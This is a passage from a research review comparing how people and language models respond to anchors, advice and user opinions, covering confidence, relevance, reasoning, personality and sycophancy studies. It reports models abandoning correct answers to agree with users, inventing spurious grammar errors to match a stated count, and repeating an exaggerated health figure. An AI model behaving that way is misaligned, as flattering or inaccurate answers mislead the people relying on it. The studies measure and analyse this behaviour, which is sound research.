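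Two of the null results conflict with the published literature. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found smaller effects in studies that offered incentives and in studies that gave directional information. Those studies may also have differed from the rest in other ways, which could explain the conflict. The metastudy provides better evidence about causes, though it is still a single project.

### Confidence and knowledge

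Outside the metastudy, the evidence that people who know more about a subject are harder to anchor is uneven. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, showed 78 people anchors that were too high or too low by a factor of 1.8, then asked them general-knowledge questions. Participants later said whether they had estimated or guessed each answer. If uncertainty strengthens anchoring, guesses should have been closer to the anchor than estimates. They reliably were on only two questions, the height of the Zugspitze mountain and the number of sugar cubes in a bottle of Coca-Cola. Many of the groups were small, so this was a weak test.

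*What have I just done?* looked at people's judgments of their own recent behaviour, which they should know a lot about. Anchors influenced these judgments as much as judgments of other people's behaviour. Perhaps general familiarity matters less than having a definite figure in mind. Someone might remember an afternoon well without knowing how many times they checked their phone.

In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) separated confidence from correctness in six small models, three each from the Llama and Qwen families. Each family had a base model, trained only to predict text; an instruction-tuned model, which had also gone through post-training; and a distilled model, trained on the output of the larger model DeepSeek-R1. The 50 questions were a random sample from the Open Anchoring Quest, a collection of data from human anchoring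 experiments. In one example, the model is told that a slot machine stopped on 64 or 79 and then asked how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died.

The models did not write an answer. Instead, Owusu and Feldman gave each question nine candidate answers, which for Gandhi ranged from 64 to 79, and calculated how probable the model found each one. They adjusted these scores for the length of the candidate and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then measured how much the anchor changed the probabilities, using the total variation distance (TVD):

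TVD = ½ × Σ |P(yᵢ | no anchor) − P(yᵢ | anchor)|

Here yᵢ is the i-th candidate, P is its probability, and the sum runs over all nine candidates. The TVD is the share of probability that moves from some candidates to others. For example, if the probabilities of three candidates changed from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%, the TVD would be 0.10. The TVD is 0 if the anchor changes none of the probabilities, and 1 if it moves all the probability to candidates that previously had none.

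Owusu and Feldman defined a model's certainty on a question as the probability of its most probable candidate answer when there was no anchor. To measure accuracy, they took the model's probability-weighted average answer without an anchor and divided its distance from the true value by the true value. They had 600 observations, one for each combination of model, question and anchor.

Greater certainty predicted greater resistance to the anchor. A one-standard-deviation increase in certainty was associated with a 0.037 decrease in TVD, or 0.052 in an analysis that allowed for differences between models and between questions. Accuracy had no detectable effect in either analysis once certainty was taken into account (p = 0.48 and 0.74). A model that was confident of a wrong answer therefore resisted the anchor about as well as one that was confident of the right answer. The main results held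 in a repeat of the analysis with 99 questions.

Part of this relationship probably follows from the arithmetic of probabilities. Suppose an anchor always divides the odds of a model's favourite candidate by 2.7. If the favourite starts at 50%, it falls to 27%. If it starts at 90%, it falls to about 77%. The more confident model loses 13 percentage points and the less confident one loses 23, although the anchor divided both models' odds by the same amount. An oddly worded sentence with no number in it could produce a similar pattern. Confident models do change their answers less, but this doesn't show that they treat anchors in any special way.

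The parallel with people is fairly close. The metastudy measured subjective knowledge, which is closer to Owusu and Feldman's measure of certainty than to their measure of accuracy, and both were associated with weaker anchoring. But any judge that combines its own estimate with other information should rely more on a cue when its estimate is less reliable, so this similarity is weak evidence that the effects have the same cause. Being unsure doesn't, however, justify giving any weight to a random number, such as one from a slot machine.

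Knowledge seems to weaken anchoring gradually in people, but gpt-oss-120b's all-or-nothing answers in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* suggest that the change is more abrupt in at least one model.

### Does post-training change the role of confidence?

Owusu and Feldman conclude that post-training strengthens the link between certainty and resistance. When they pooled the two base models, a one-standard-deviation increase in certainty reduced TVD by 0.012, which was not statistically significant. The reduction was 0.072 larger in the instruction-tuned models and 0.054 larger in the distilled models.

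The results for individual models are less clear. The table shows the change in TVD for each standard deviation increase in certainty. A more negative number means certainty gave more protection.

| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.055 | −0.053 | −0.066 |
| Qwen | −0.023 | −0.084 | −0.017 |

Instruction tuning barely changed the link between certainty and resistance in Llama but changed it a lot in Qwen. The distilled Qwen model had the weakest link, although it comes from a version of Qwen that specialises in mathematics, so distillation is not the only difference in its training. Owusu and Feldman suggest that each base model does have the link, but that it mostly disappears when their results are pooled because the two models' confidence scales don't match. If that is right, post-training may mainly make confidence levels more comparable between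 models. With only two model families, it is hard to conclude more, and there is no human counterpart for comparison.

### Relevance

An anchor's relevance is one of the most important moderators of anchoring in people. Exploratory analyses in the metastudy suggest that diagnosticity and extremity matter most. The meta-analysis found reduced or null effects for random numbers and for anchors from a different dimension, such as a length given before a question about weight.

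Models vary much more in how they respond to irrelevance. When Jhang described the anchor as random, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b hardly followed it, while Qwen3-8B practically repeated it. The label "random" evidently had very little effect on Qwen3-8B, and a more relevant anchor could hardly have had a greater effect on its answers.

Owusu and Feldman's models also responded to the slot machine, with the model's average answer moving towards the number in 82.5% of cases. Numbers that people merely happen to see have an effect close to zero. This suggests that small models are less able than people to disregard a stray number, but the method used on the models is more sensitive. Reading a model's probabilities directly can reveal a shift too small to change its written answer. People give a single estimate, so a similarly small change in what they consider likely would be very hard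 to detect.

Relevance therefore affects some strong models broadly as it affects people, but has a much weaker effect on at least one small model. With confidence, by contrast, even small models behave roughly as people do.

### Extremity and direction

The metastudy found larger effects with more extreme anchors, but people's estimates may still have moved much less than the anchors did. It matters for safety as well as theory whether models' estimates also move much less than the anchors do, since a typing error can easily add a few zeros to a number in a prompt.

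The main model experiments do not test extreme anchors, because those that Jhang and Huang and colleagues used were all within a factor of two of the true answer. A model that copies its anchor would keep an index near 1 however extreme the anchor became, whereas a model that checks whether the anchor is plausible would ignore it past some point. Asking the same questions with anchors 2, 20 and 200 times the true answer would be an easy way to distinguish these possibilities.

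There is more evidence about the anchor's direction. Owusu and Feldman found that high anchors changed the probabilities more than low anchors did in all six models. The difference was statistically significant in four of them, and it was largest when the model was moderately certain. In the instruction-tuned models, low anchors hardly worked as anchors. After a low anchor, the average answer moved towards it in 64% of cases for Llama and 50% for Qwen, compared with 78% and 86% after a high anchor. Chance would produce 50%, so Qwen's shifts after low anchors look like general instability.

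The choice of candidate answers may contribute to this asymmetry. In the Gandhi example, four of the nine candidates (76, 77, 78 and 79) are within three years of the high anchor, but only two (64 and 67) are within three years of the low one. If a stray number makes similar numbers more probable, the high anchor has more candidates to affect. It is unclear how many of the other questions have lopsided candidates.

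The metastudy doesn't provide a human counterpart, because it compares high-anchor groups with low-anchor groups, which shows only the combined effect of the two anchors. Measuring each effect separately requires a group without an anchor. Whether the anchor is high or low may well matter in people too, especially for quantities such as weights and distances, where a low anchor can't go below zero but a high anchor has no upper limit.

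### Cognitive load in people

Psychologists disagree about whether distraction strengthens anchoring. If people begin at the anchor and adjust towards a better answer, anything that interrupts the adjustment should leave them closer to the anchor. Epley and Gilovich reported evidence for this in 2005 and 2006, mostly for anchors that people generate themselves. For example, someone who doesn't know an animal's gestation period may start from the human figure of nine months and adjust.

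Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, repeated three of these studies with 657 participants in total. They tested cognitive load, forewarning about anchoring, and need for cognition, which is the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. They found robust anchoring effects but no evidence that any of the three factors changed them, for either self-generated or experimenter-provided anchors. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists another failed replication (Kroworsch and colleagues, 2021), which found evidence against an effect of forewarning on self-generated anchors.

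This appears to contradict the metastudy, which found that load strengthens anchoring. The most likely explanation is sample size, though the load tasks may have differed in difficulty. The type of anchor can't explain the difference, since the metastudy used experimenter-provided anchors and the replications found no effect of load for those either.

To detect the effect of load, a study must estimate the anchoring effect with and without load and compare the results. This takes far more participants than detecting anchoring itself. Suppose one replication had a third of the 657 participants, divided them equally between the four combinations of anchor and load, and asked each person a single question. By a rough calculation, its estimate of how much load changes Cohen's d would have a margin of error of about ±0.53, compared with about ±0.18 for the metastudy's 1,968 participants. Asking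 several questions per person would narrow both margins. On these assumptions, a replication would usually miss an increase in d from 0.8 to 1.1, and the metastudy would usually find it.

Cognitive load therefore probably strengthens anchoring in people by a modest amount. But the replications are still a good reason to doubt the larger claim that anchoring is mainly a failure of effort, and so easy to switch on and off by distracting people.

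### Room to reason in models

Cognitive load has no exact equivalent in models, because a second task can't distract a model the way it distracts a person. The closest comparison is probably between models that write a long chain of thought and models that answer at once. The evidence on that comparison also conflicts.

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, studied reasoning in simulated price negotiations. One model played the seller and another the buyer, and they bargained over 161 items from an online marketplace. In the anchoring condition, the prompt instructed the seller to begin above its target price. In a further condition, the prompt also told the buyer about the seller's tactic. There were 322 negotiations in each condition. The researchers measured the buyer's result as a utility:

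buyer's utility = (highest acceptable price − agreed price) ÷ (highest acceptable price − buyer's target price)

A utility of 1 means the buyer paid its target price, and 0 means it paid the highest acceptable price. Takenami and colleagues set that limit 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's target but did not tell the buyer what it was, so a negative utility does not mean the buyer knowingly exceeded it.

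The seller's tactic left all four non-reasoning models worse off when they negotiated against copies of themselves, with average losses of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. To test whether reasoning made a difference, the researchers kept the seller the same and compared different buyers. They compared GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1, and Qwen2.5 with QwQ, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5.

| Buyer | Utility without the tactic | Loss from the tactic | Loss when the buyer knew about it |
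|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

The reasoning models were better negotiators in every condition, but they were not always less anchored. Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces anchoring, and QwQ did lose less to anchoring than Qwen2.5 whether or not the prompt described the tactic. However, o1 lost significantly less than GPT-4o only when the prompt described the tactic. Without that description, the two lost about the same amount.

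It is also unclear how much of the buyers' loss came from anchoring. In one apartment negotiation between two copies of GPT-4o, the seller opened at $2,550 without the tactic and they agreed on $2,150. With the tactic, the seller opened at $2,750 and they agreed on $2,450. The final price rose by $300, although the opening offer rose by only $200. This could be chance, or a seller told to use anchoring may bargain harder in general. Fixing the seller's later offers and varying only the first would show how much the first offer matters by itself.

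Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found that reasoning did not reduce anchoring. He gave seven models, mostly from 2025, short business scenarios with and without an anchor and asked them to choose a point on a numbered scale. Answers shifted towards the anchor in all seven models, by an average of 16% of the scale's length. He then requested different amounts of reasoning, up to 8,192 tokens (the text fragments that models read and write), and recorded how many tokens the models used.

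More reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring, but Kraishan's requests often had little effect on how much the models reasoned. The reasoning version of Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 tokens at the highest ceiling, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every ceiling above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 could not run without reasoning and often exceeded the lowest ceiling. The study also used only five anchoring scenarios. It is good evidence that a few hundred tokens of reasoning do not eliminate anchoring, but it could easily have missed a moderate reduction.

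Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. A model acting as a buyer in a negotiation has a target price, and a longer chain of thought gives it more chances to return to that price. A model estimating an unfamiliar quantity may have no such target, so even after long reasoning it could have no better starting point than the anchor. Neither study tested this explanation, and QwQ improved without any information about the tactic, which shows that reasoning can sometimes help in other ways.

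### Stable differences between judges

People do not seem to differ consistently in how easily they are anchored. Röseler and colleagues calculated 146 average correlations between questions, from studies with 9,825 participants in total. Only 33 of these correlations exceeded 0.3, a common minimum for reliable measurement.

Most of the susceptibility scores that seemed reliable were not valid. Suppose every anchor in a test is too high. A person who tends to give large numbers will answer close to the anchor on every question and seem very suggestible, even if they would have given the same answers without anchors. In most of the studies where susceptibility seemed consistent, people with high scores had simply given higher estimates.

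Asking more questions should raise reliability if the problem is only noise. A standard formula implies that 17 questions with an average correlation of 0.126 between them would have a reliability of about 0.71, just above the usual minimum of 0.7. Weber and Röseler had 17 usable questions on varied subjects, with a mixture of high and low anchors. Anchoring was significant on 14 of them, even though the researchers had explained the effect to participants and asked them to resist it. Yet of the four ways they scored susceptibility, the best had a reliability of 0.15, and the other three had negative values, which they set to zero. Their sample was small, but the result makes it less likely that earlier tests missed a stable trait only because they were short.

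This would explain why research on personality and anchoring is inconsistent, since a score that doesn't measure anything stable about a person cannot correlate consistently with their personality. Takenami and colleagues note that one human study linked openness and agreeableness to weaker anchoring, another found a relationship only with extraversion, and two found none.

Takenami and colleagues also gave their models personalities by putting adjectives linked to each trait in the prompt, sometimes with "very" or "a bit" to set the strength. They compared each buyer's assigned traits with its loss from the seller's tactic. Across six models and five traits, the correlations ranged from −0.092 to 0.100, and none was significant. The result matches the human one, but it may have the same weakness. Each loss is the difference between two negotiation outcomes that both vary a great deal for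 other reasons, so a weak relationship would be hard to detect. The adjectives are also instructions about how to act, and they may change a model's tone without changing how it weighs a price.

The gap between the two models in Jhang's results depended heavily on the answer format. When he asked for one answer, the index was 0.946 for Qwen3-8B and 0.039 for gpt-oss-120b, a 24-fold difference. Asking for five weighted estimates instead changed the indices to 0.338 and 0.197, less than a twofold difference. Kraishan's seven models also differed by less than a factor of two, with average scores between 0.11 and 0.20 on his scale.

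Models can differ in their susceptibility to anchors far more than people seem to, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the task and on how the model has to answer. To test whether susceptibility is a stable property of a model, researchers would need to give many models many anchoring questions and check whether the same models are the most anchored each time, as Röseler and colleagues did for people. Noise would be less of a problem than with people, because an experimenter can ask a model each question hundreds of times and average the answers.

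The table marks each moderator as the same in people and models, different, or untested on comparable terms.

| Moderator | People | Models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence or knowledge | Probably strengthens anchoring, with some null results | Strengthens it | Same |
| Low relevance of the anchor | Weakens it | Small effects in some strong models, near-total adoption in one small model | Same in some models, different in others |
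| More extreme anchor | Strengthens it | Main experiments use a narrow range | Untested |
| High rather than low anchor | Metastudy does not separate the two | High anchors stronger in six small models | Untested |
| Less capacity to think | Load probably strengthens it modestly | No exact equivalent; extra reasoning has mixed results | Untested |
| Personality | No consistent relationship | No relationship with assigned traits | Same, on weak evidence |
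| Stable differences between judges | Little sign of any | Large on some tasks, small on others | Possibly different |

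## Does a model weigh an opinion as a person weighs advice?

On current evidence, a model probably does not weigh an opinion as a person weighs advice. People tend to give advice less weight than it deserves, while language models often give up a right answer because someone in the prompt endorses a wrong one. The difference is smaller when the model has already answered and can see its answer, and some recent models hardly respond to a user's opinion in conversation. Researchers have also rarely measured the same quantity in people and in models.

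Advice is a better human comparison than anchoring here because an opinion, unlike a random number, may be evidence. The test is therefore whether the model changes its answer by the right amount in response.

### How people weigh advice

In the usual experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists calculate

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

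Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 200 coins, hears an adviser say 300, and settles on 230. The weight of advice is 30/100, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. If the two estimates are unbiased, independent and equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, which gives their simple average.

People usually fall short of that, with typical average weights of about 0.3 to 0.4, which means they move roughly a third of the way towards the adviser. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting and argued that it happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Bonaccio and Dalal found the same tendency across the research they reviewed in *Advice taking and decision-making* (2006). According to *Seeking advice*, it is the most consistent finding on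 how people revise their judgments, but people combine their estimate with the advice in only some cases. A group with an average weight of 0.3 can therefore include many people who didn't move at all.

People respond to the quality of the source. *Too arrogant for their own good* cites evidence that they use advice more when it comes from experienced or confident people, and when it is expensive. Discounting advice may also be more sensible than it looks in the laboratory. According to *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, participants would earn more by taking more advice, but outside the laboratory, trusting the wrong person can have very serious consequences.

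People do not always discount advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made a forecast, saw recommendations from two AI systems, and then revised their forecast. In the final forecasts, people gave a weight of 0.35 to their own initial forecast, 0.37 to one system's recommendation and 0.28 to the other's. If the three were independent and equally good, the best weight for each would be a third, so these people did not obviously give their own forecast too much weight.

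People resist advice but move a long way towards arbitrary anchors, with an anchoring index often above 0.4. Much of this difference probably arises because people in advice experiments already have their own estimate to hold on to when they receive the advice. A fair comparison would therefore have the model answer before it sees the opinion, but many experiments on models put the opinion in the same message as the question.

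### Measurements in models

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used a procedure close to the one used with people. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and recorded the probability it gave to each. A second message then gave another model's choice and how often that model was right. The researchers invented this other model, so they could set its answer and accuracy as they liked. They could also show Gemma its own first answer or replace it with "xx".

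Because the stated accuracy was a number, they could calculate how far the advice should have moved Gemma. Suppose the model is 80% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

and it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice. In the example, this would take it down to about 37%, and the model would switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma had almost exactly the right effect, with a ratio of 1.095.

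When told that the adviser's accuracy was 50% and that this was random chance, Gemma still switched its answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. This looks more like anchoring on a random number than taking advice.

When Gemma could see its first answer, opposing advice changed that answer 39.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. Gemma still overreacted to the advice, but seeing its first answer also made it more confident in that answer. The second error was slightly larger, so its confidence in the first answer was about 9 percentage points too high on average. People in advice experiments always know their first answer, so this is the fairer comparison, and here Gemma erred in the same direction as people. The explanation can't be quite the same, though, because Gemma's first answer was a single letter with no reasons attached.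 GPT-4o showed the same two tendencies, but all the models in the study are now old.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested twelve models and asked how much of a model's earlier opinion survives when a candidate answer arrives from outside. They work in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where Bayes' rule becomes simple addition:

log-odds after = w × log-odds before + pull of the evidence

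A rational judge has w = 1, since evidence should add to what the judge already believed. On arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested. If a model assigns its own answer 20 times the probability of the suggested one, w = 0.4 reduces that ratio to about 3.3 before the new evidence is counted. The weight people keep on their own estimate is a different measure, a share of an average, and should be well below 1 when the adviser is good. Still, the models' error is the opposite of egocentric discounting, because they give their own earlier answer too little weight.

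Kawada and Kellis also found that w was larger when a user proposed the answer than when a tool did, so users swayed the models less than tools did. A wrong answer was more persuasive if the model already found it plausible. For 4 × 28 + 15, a calculator that reports 137 instead of 127 may mislead the model more than one that reports an error the model would never have made.

Models can follow a source even when they are able to see that it is wrong. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as a customer retention rate. They measured the influence of one source, an analyst, with a version of weight of advice that starts from the average of the other sources instead of the model's own first estimate. A model that weighted all four sources equally would give the analyst a score of 0.25.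 When the analyst described a plausible method and gave valid statistics, the scores ranged from 0.24 for Qwen 32B to 0.72 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

It is reasonable to give more weight to a source that explains its method, but the models gave nearly as much when the source's statistics were impossible, such as a confidence interval far too narrow for the sample. In one case, the other sources put retention at around 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval "suspicious" in its reasoning, then estimated retention at 52 to 55%, which gives the analyst's figure a weight of more than 0.8. When asked to review the same kind of claim by itself, the models nearly always noticed that the interval was too narrow.

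*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) introduced the most useful current measure for opinions given without any statistics, also called the Pander Score. The researchers wrote prompts about 349 propositions, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each one. Other models then judged how much belief the prompt and the reply each expressed. The score is the slope of the reply's belief on the prompt's, in log-odds, multiplied by 100, so a score of 20 means that the reply moves about a fifth as far as the user's stance.

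In conversation, the leading models of August 2026 ranged from +1 for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2, with GPT-5.6 Sol at +7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash at +16. Expressed as weights, these scores would be 0.01 to 0.28, below the human average for advice. However, Botas and colleagues chose topics on which users were unlikely to know more than the model and removed prompts that contained new evidence, so the right weight was close to zero, whereas human advisers in experiments usually know something relevant. The ranking of models is fairly stable, but the scores vary by 8 to 22 points depending on which model wrote the prompts.

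### The same wrong answer from different sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested directly whether it matters that the opinion is the user's. They took multiple-choice questions that four leading models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, and varied who endorsed it. To make the wrong option tempting, they used the one that Llama-3.3-70B found most plausible.

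The models followed credible outside sources, such as a professor or a textbook, far more often than they followed the user. They were especially likely to follow an answer from a lookup tool, but for most of them, a user's report that a tool had given the answer had nearly as much effect. When the prompt stated how often an independent source had been right (20%, 50% or 90%), the models followed the source more often as the figure rose.

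In the next test, the user endorsed one wrong answer and an outside source endorsed another. When the models changed their answers, they sided with the more trustworthy source over the user, often by a large margin. In all these respects, the models resemble people, who also listen more to experts. But the models already knew the right answers, so changing them was a mistake, even when the models ranked the sources sensibly.

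The last of these experiments separated the user's role as a source of information from their role as an audience. In one condition, the prompt said that the user would see the answer and could respond. In the other, it said that only a private grader would see the answer and that the user could never learn it. Both prompts said that only factual correctness would affect the score. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

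This result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions about the audience. Shapira and colleagues therefore checked whether the models understood who would see the response and could act on that information. They asked the models about the audience and added a second task to some prompts, in which one choice earned points only if the user received the response and the other earned a fixed number regardless.

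### Do models seek approval?

The more familiar explanation of sycophancy is that training teaches models to produce responses that people approve of. During post-training, developers often reward a model for responses that get high ratings from people or from a preference model, a program that predicts people's ratings. Both tend to give higher ratings to responses that agree with the user. A model trained this way could learn to agree with the user even when the user is wrong.

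Shapira and colleagues propose instead that sycophancy about facts is in-context updating that gives too much weight to the user's claim. Their view explains why models defer to textbooks and tools, though they have no reason to seek approval from either, why a source's stated accuracy matters, and why they follow a better source over the user. The approval account predicts none of these results, but it doesn't rule them out.

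The private grader is evidence against only one version of the approval account, in which a model works out who is watching and flatters them. Training could also produce a habit of agreeing with users whether or not anyone is watching, much as a person who has spent years in a deferential job may defer to strangers. If so, approval explains how the user's claims came to have too much weight, and updating describes what the model does with them.

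Some of Shapira and colleagues' own results fit the approval account better. Models followed an unsupported claim more often when the user presented it as their own than when the user attributed it to a friend or another person, and there is no obvious reason why the user's guess should be better evidence than a friend's.

Two small open models also gave way to wishes. The researchers tried statements such as "I'd be pleased if you said {b}", where {b} is a wrong option, along with matching expressions of doubt. Llama-3.1-8B gave way on 57.7% of questions, compared with 57.4% for ordinary statements of belief and doubt. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 73.6% and 51.3%. A wish is not evidence about a fact, so a model that was only updating on evidence should have ignored it. The models may have been seeking approval, or they may have read the wish as an instruction.

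Models may also respond differently to a user's wishes than to a user's arguments. When a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) told Llama to avoid being overly agreeable, its rate of giving way to wishes fell from 57.7% to 4.3%, but its rate of giving way to arguments for the wrong answer fell only from 89.7% to 79.2%. Qwen showed the same pattern less strongly. The two effects don't seem to come from a single process, although the prompt was an imprecise intervention that also badly damaged Llama's performance on general-knowledge tests.

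A direct test of the approval account would compare models before and after post-training. If approval is responsible, the user's opinion should gain more influence over the model during post-training than a friend's opinion does. If models simply update on whatever is in the context, post-training should affect the influence of both opinions about equally.

### The cost of resisting the user

Whichever account is right, a model that resists users may also resist good advice. To test this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had initially got wrong and had the user or a credible source endorse the right answer, so that half the suggestions were helpful and half harmful. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the credible source's, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

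Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, but it barely distinguished the source from the user. Attributing a suggestion to the source instead of the user multiplied Opus 5's odds of adopting it by about 1.4, compared with roughly 14 for Sonnet 5. These figures don't show that Sonnet 5 used advice better. With helpful and harmful suggestions in equal numbers, a model would get half the questions right whether it adopted every suggestion or none. To compare the models' judgment, we would need separate adoption rates for right and wrong suggestions.

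The models might differ only in how firmly they hold their answers, which would affect their response to any source. The researchers therefore also compared each model with itself, before and after measures to reduce sycophancy. System prompts that mentioned only the user made the models less responsive both to the user and to other sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four frontier models).

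They then looked for a shared cause inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it turns input into output. The researchers estimated how much removing each weight would suppress sycophantic answers and how much it would disturb ordinary ones. In each model, they set 1,000 weights to zero, about one in ten million of those eligible. They chose weights that seemed important for sycophancy and spared those that mattered most for other tasks. General performance stayed close to the original. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect on sycophancy.

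The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it endorsed, before and after the researchers removed the weights. An increase of 5.59 multiplies the odds by about 270, and an increase of 3.63 by about 38.

| Claim in the prompt | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

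In Llama, useful updating fell by more than half, while the effect of the user's errors fell by only about a third. The trade-off was milder in Qwen, which lost a quarter of the useful effect and about two-fifths of the harmful one. When the selection was repeated using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same as before. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so sycophancy and useful updating seem to depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

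Removing the weights did not consistently reduce other kinds of sycophancy, such as overpraising a user's poem, perhaps because praise doesn't require the model to change its answer to a factual question. The approval account may well explain flattery better than it explains factual deference.

Pradhan and Goley found a similar trade-off with bad statistics. They gave the models a checklist of the exact checks that would expose the impossible figures. For Claude Opus 4.5, this reduced the weight on the analyst's impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28, but also the weight on valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. They describe this as blanket skepticism, which seems too harsh for Opus 4.5, since its weight on the impossible statistics fell about twice as far. Several other models did worse. With the checklist, Qwen 32B put more weight on both kinds.

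### When the cue may be an instruction

A person can decline advice. A sentence in a prompt, however, may be an instruction to produce something specific, and following it is then neither anchoring nor deference in the ordinary sense. For example, in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked six models to find the grammatical errors in 123 passages by learners of English. Some prompts stated that the passage contained "exactly" a certain number of errors, either two more or two fewer than a human annotator had found.

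The numbers stated in the prompts differed by four, and the counts reported by the GPT and Claude models differed by 3.28 to 3.74, an anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94. The two Gemini models' counts differed by only 0.14 to 0.21 errors, but these models reported too few errors whatever number the prompt contained, so they were not necessarily better at judging how many errors there were.

Telling the models how many errors to expect changed how many they reported far more than it improved their proofreading. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when it was given no number. When told there were six, it reported six, and the five it added were all spurious. In a further test with 83 passages, Yang compared prompts that gave the true number with prompts that gave none. On a scale from 0 to 1, giving the true number raised the average score for matching the number of errors by 0.22,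 but raised the score for making the right corrections by only 0.04.

Yang notes that his experiment can't separate anchoring from imitation or instruction following. The results favour instruction following, at least for high numbers. The GPT and Claude models repeated the high number exactly in 93 to 100% of cases. A judge who weighed that number against their own count would often settle between the two. GPT-5.4 listed about seven more errors than the annotator when it was given no number, but it matched the high number every time it was given one.

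But the number could also be evidence. Someone who writes "exactly six" presumably has an answer key, and the number suggests how strict the model should be about minor faults. A simple test would be to attribute the number to an earlier reader who is often wrong, or to a random draw. If the models then stopped matching it, they had probably been treating it as an instruction or as reliable information. If they still matched it, anchoring or imitation would be more likely.

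Botas and colleagues' results also suggest that models defer more when the user assigns a task. They compared conversational prompts with instructions that took a claim for granted, such as a request for a report based on it. They kept only instructions where the claim's truth seemed important. All 18 models deferred more to the instructions. Claude Fable 5 rose from +1 to +19, and GLM-5.2 from +28 to +70. Neither set of prompts was meant to contain new evidence, so updating on evidence doesn't easily explain the increase.

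A model can follow an instruction without accepting everything in it. When one user asked for a health sign that included an exaggerated figure, Grok 4.6 repeated the figure, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign but corrected the figure.

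## How long does the influence of a cue last?

An anchor can still affect a person's judgment weeks later, though usually less than at first. A cue affects a language model for as long as the cue, or something it has shaped, stays in the context. The passage of time makes no difference to a model, so comparing the two in days or weeks is not very meaningful.

### Anchors after a delay

*The durability of anchoring effects* (Mussweiler, 2001) found that anchors still influenced people's estimates a week later. According to *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, the effect was as large after the week as it was immediately. *Elaboration and consequences of anchored estimates* (Blankenship, Wegener and colleagues, 2008) used a similar delay but found that the effect shrank.

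The reason may be that Blankenship and colleagues distracted some of their participants with a second task. Anchors influenced both groups, but the influence lasted longer in participants who could think without distraction, who were also harder to talk out of their estimates afterwards. The average effect could therefore have shrunk mainly because it faded in the distracted group.

*The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* tried to test both factors together. Its 176 participants either read an average melting rate for some glaciers or calculated it themselves, and some of them watched a three-minute comedy video before giving their own estimate. Neither the calculation nor the video made a significant difference. But the researchers worked out that they would have needed 1,844 participants to detect an effect of delay as small as the one they observed. Averaging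 numbers on a calculator also requires little thought about whether the result is plausible.

In *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, Yoon and Fong (2019) tested much longer delays. They asked students about goods such as a cordless mouse, a humidifier and a restaurant dinner. Each student drew a random price between $0 and $99, said whether they would buy each item at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Each student had a 5% chance of having to carry out one of these decisions with real money.

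Among the 150 students who completed the study, a random price $1 higher raised the average offer by 24 cents at first and by 12 cents after four or eight weeks, equivalent to anchoring indices of 0.24 and 0.12. Most of the drop happened in the first week. Because the anchors were random and the students were buying, the result also suggests that randomness alone does not explain why the dice experiments on selling prices found so little anchoring.

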